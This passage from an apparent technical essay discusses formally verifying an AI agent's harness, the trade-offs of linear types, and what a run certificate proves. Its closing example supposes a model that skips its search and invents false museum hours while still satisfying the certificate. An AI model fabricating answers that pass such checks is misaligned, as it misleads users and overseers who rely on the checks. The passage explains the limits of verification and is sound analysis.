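A vendor could also reduce the work by verifying less code. For a harness written in Python, a proof about the machine code would have to cover the interpreter too, which is far larger than the harness. `Main`, `Look` and `Stub` fit on a page, so a vendor could compile them as a small separate program, route all tool traffic through it, and leave the rest of the harness unverified.

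Proofs that are easy to produce also weaken the case for linear types, because a developer doesn't need a special language if an AI can prove directly that an ordinary loop stops and always sends `done`. Types still have two advantages. A customer can read L_10 in a minute and see what it guarantees, while understanding a theorem about machine code takes an expert. Developers can also rerun a type checker after every edit without having to find a new proof.

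### A certified run that finds nothing

Suppose the search service is down all morning. The model asks for the museum's hours in ten different ways. `Stub` makes 30 attempts and returns "no answer" ten times. The last model call also times out, so `Main` displays the standard apology. The run uses all 32 messages and nearly all of its 26 minutes, and every statement in the certificate is true of it.

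The certificate would still be correct if the model skipped the search and wrote that the museum opens at ten on Sundays, even though it is closed that day. To find out whether the agent did its job, someone has to compare the answer with the museum's actual hours.
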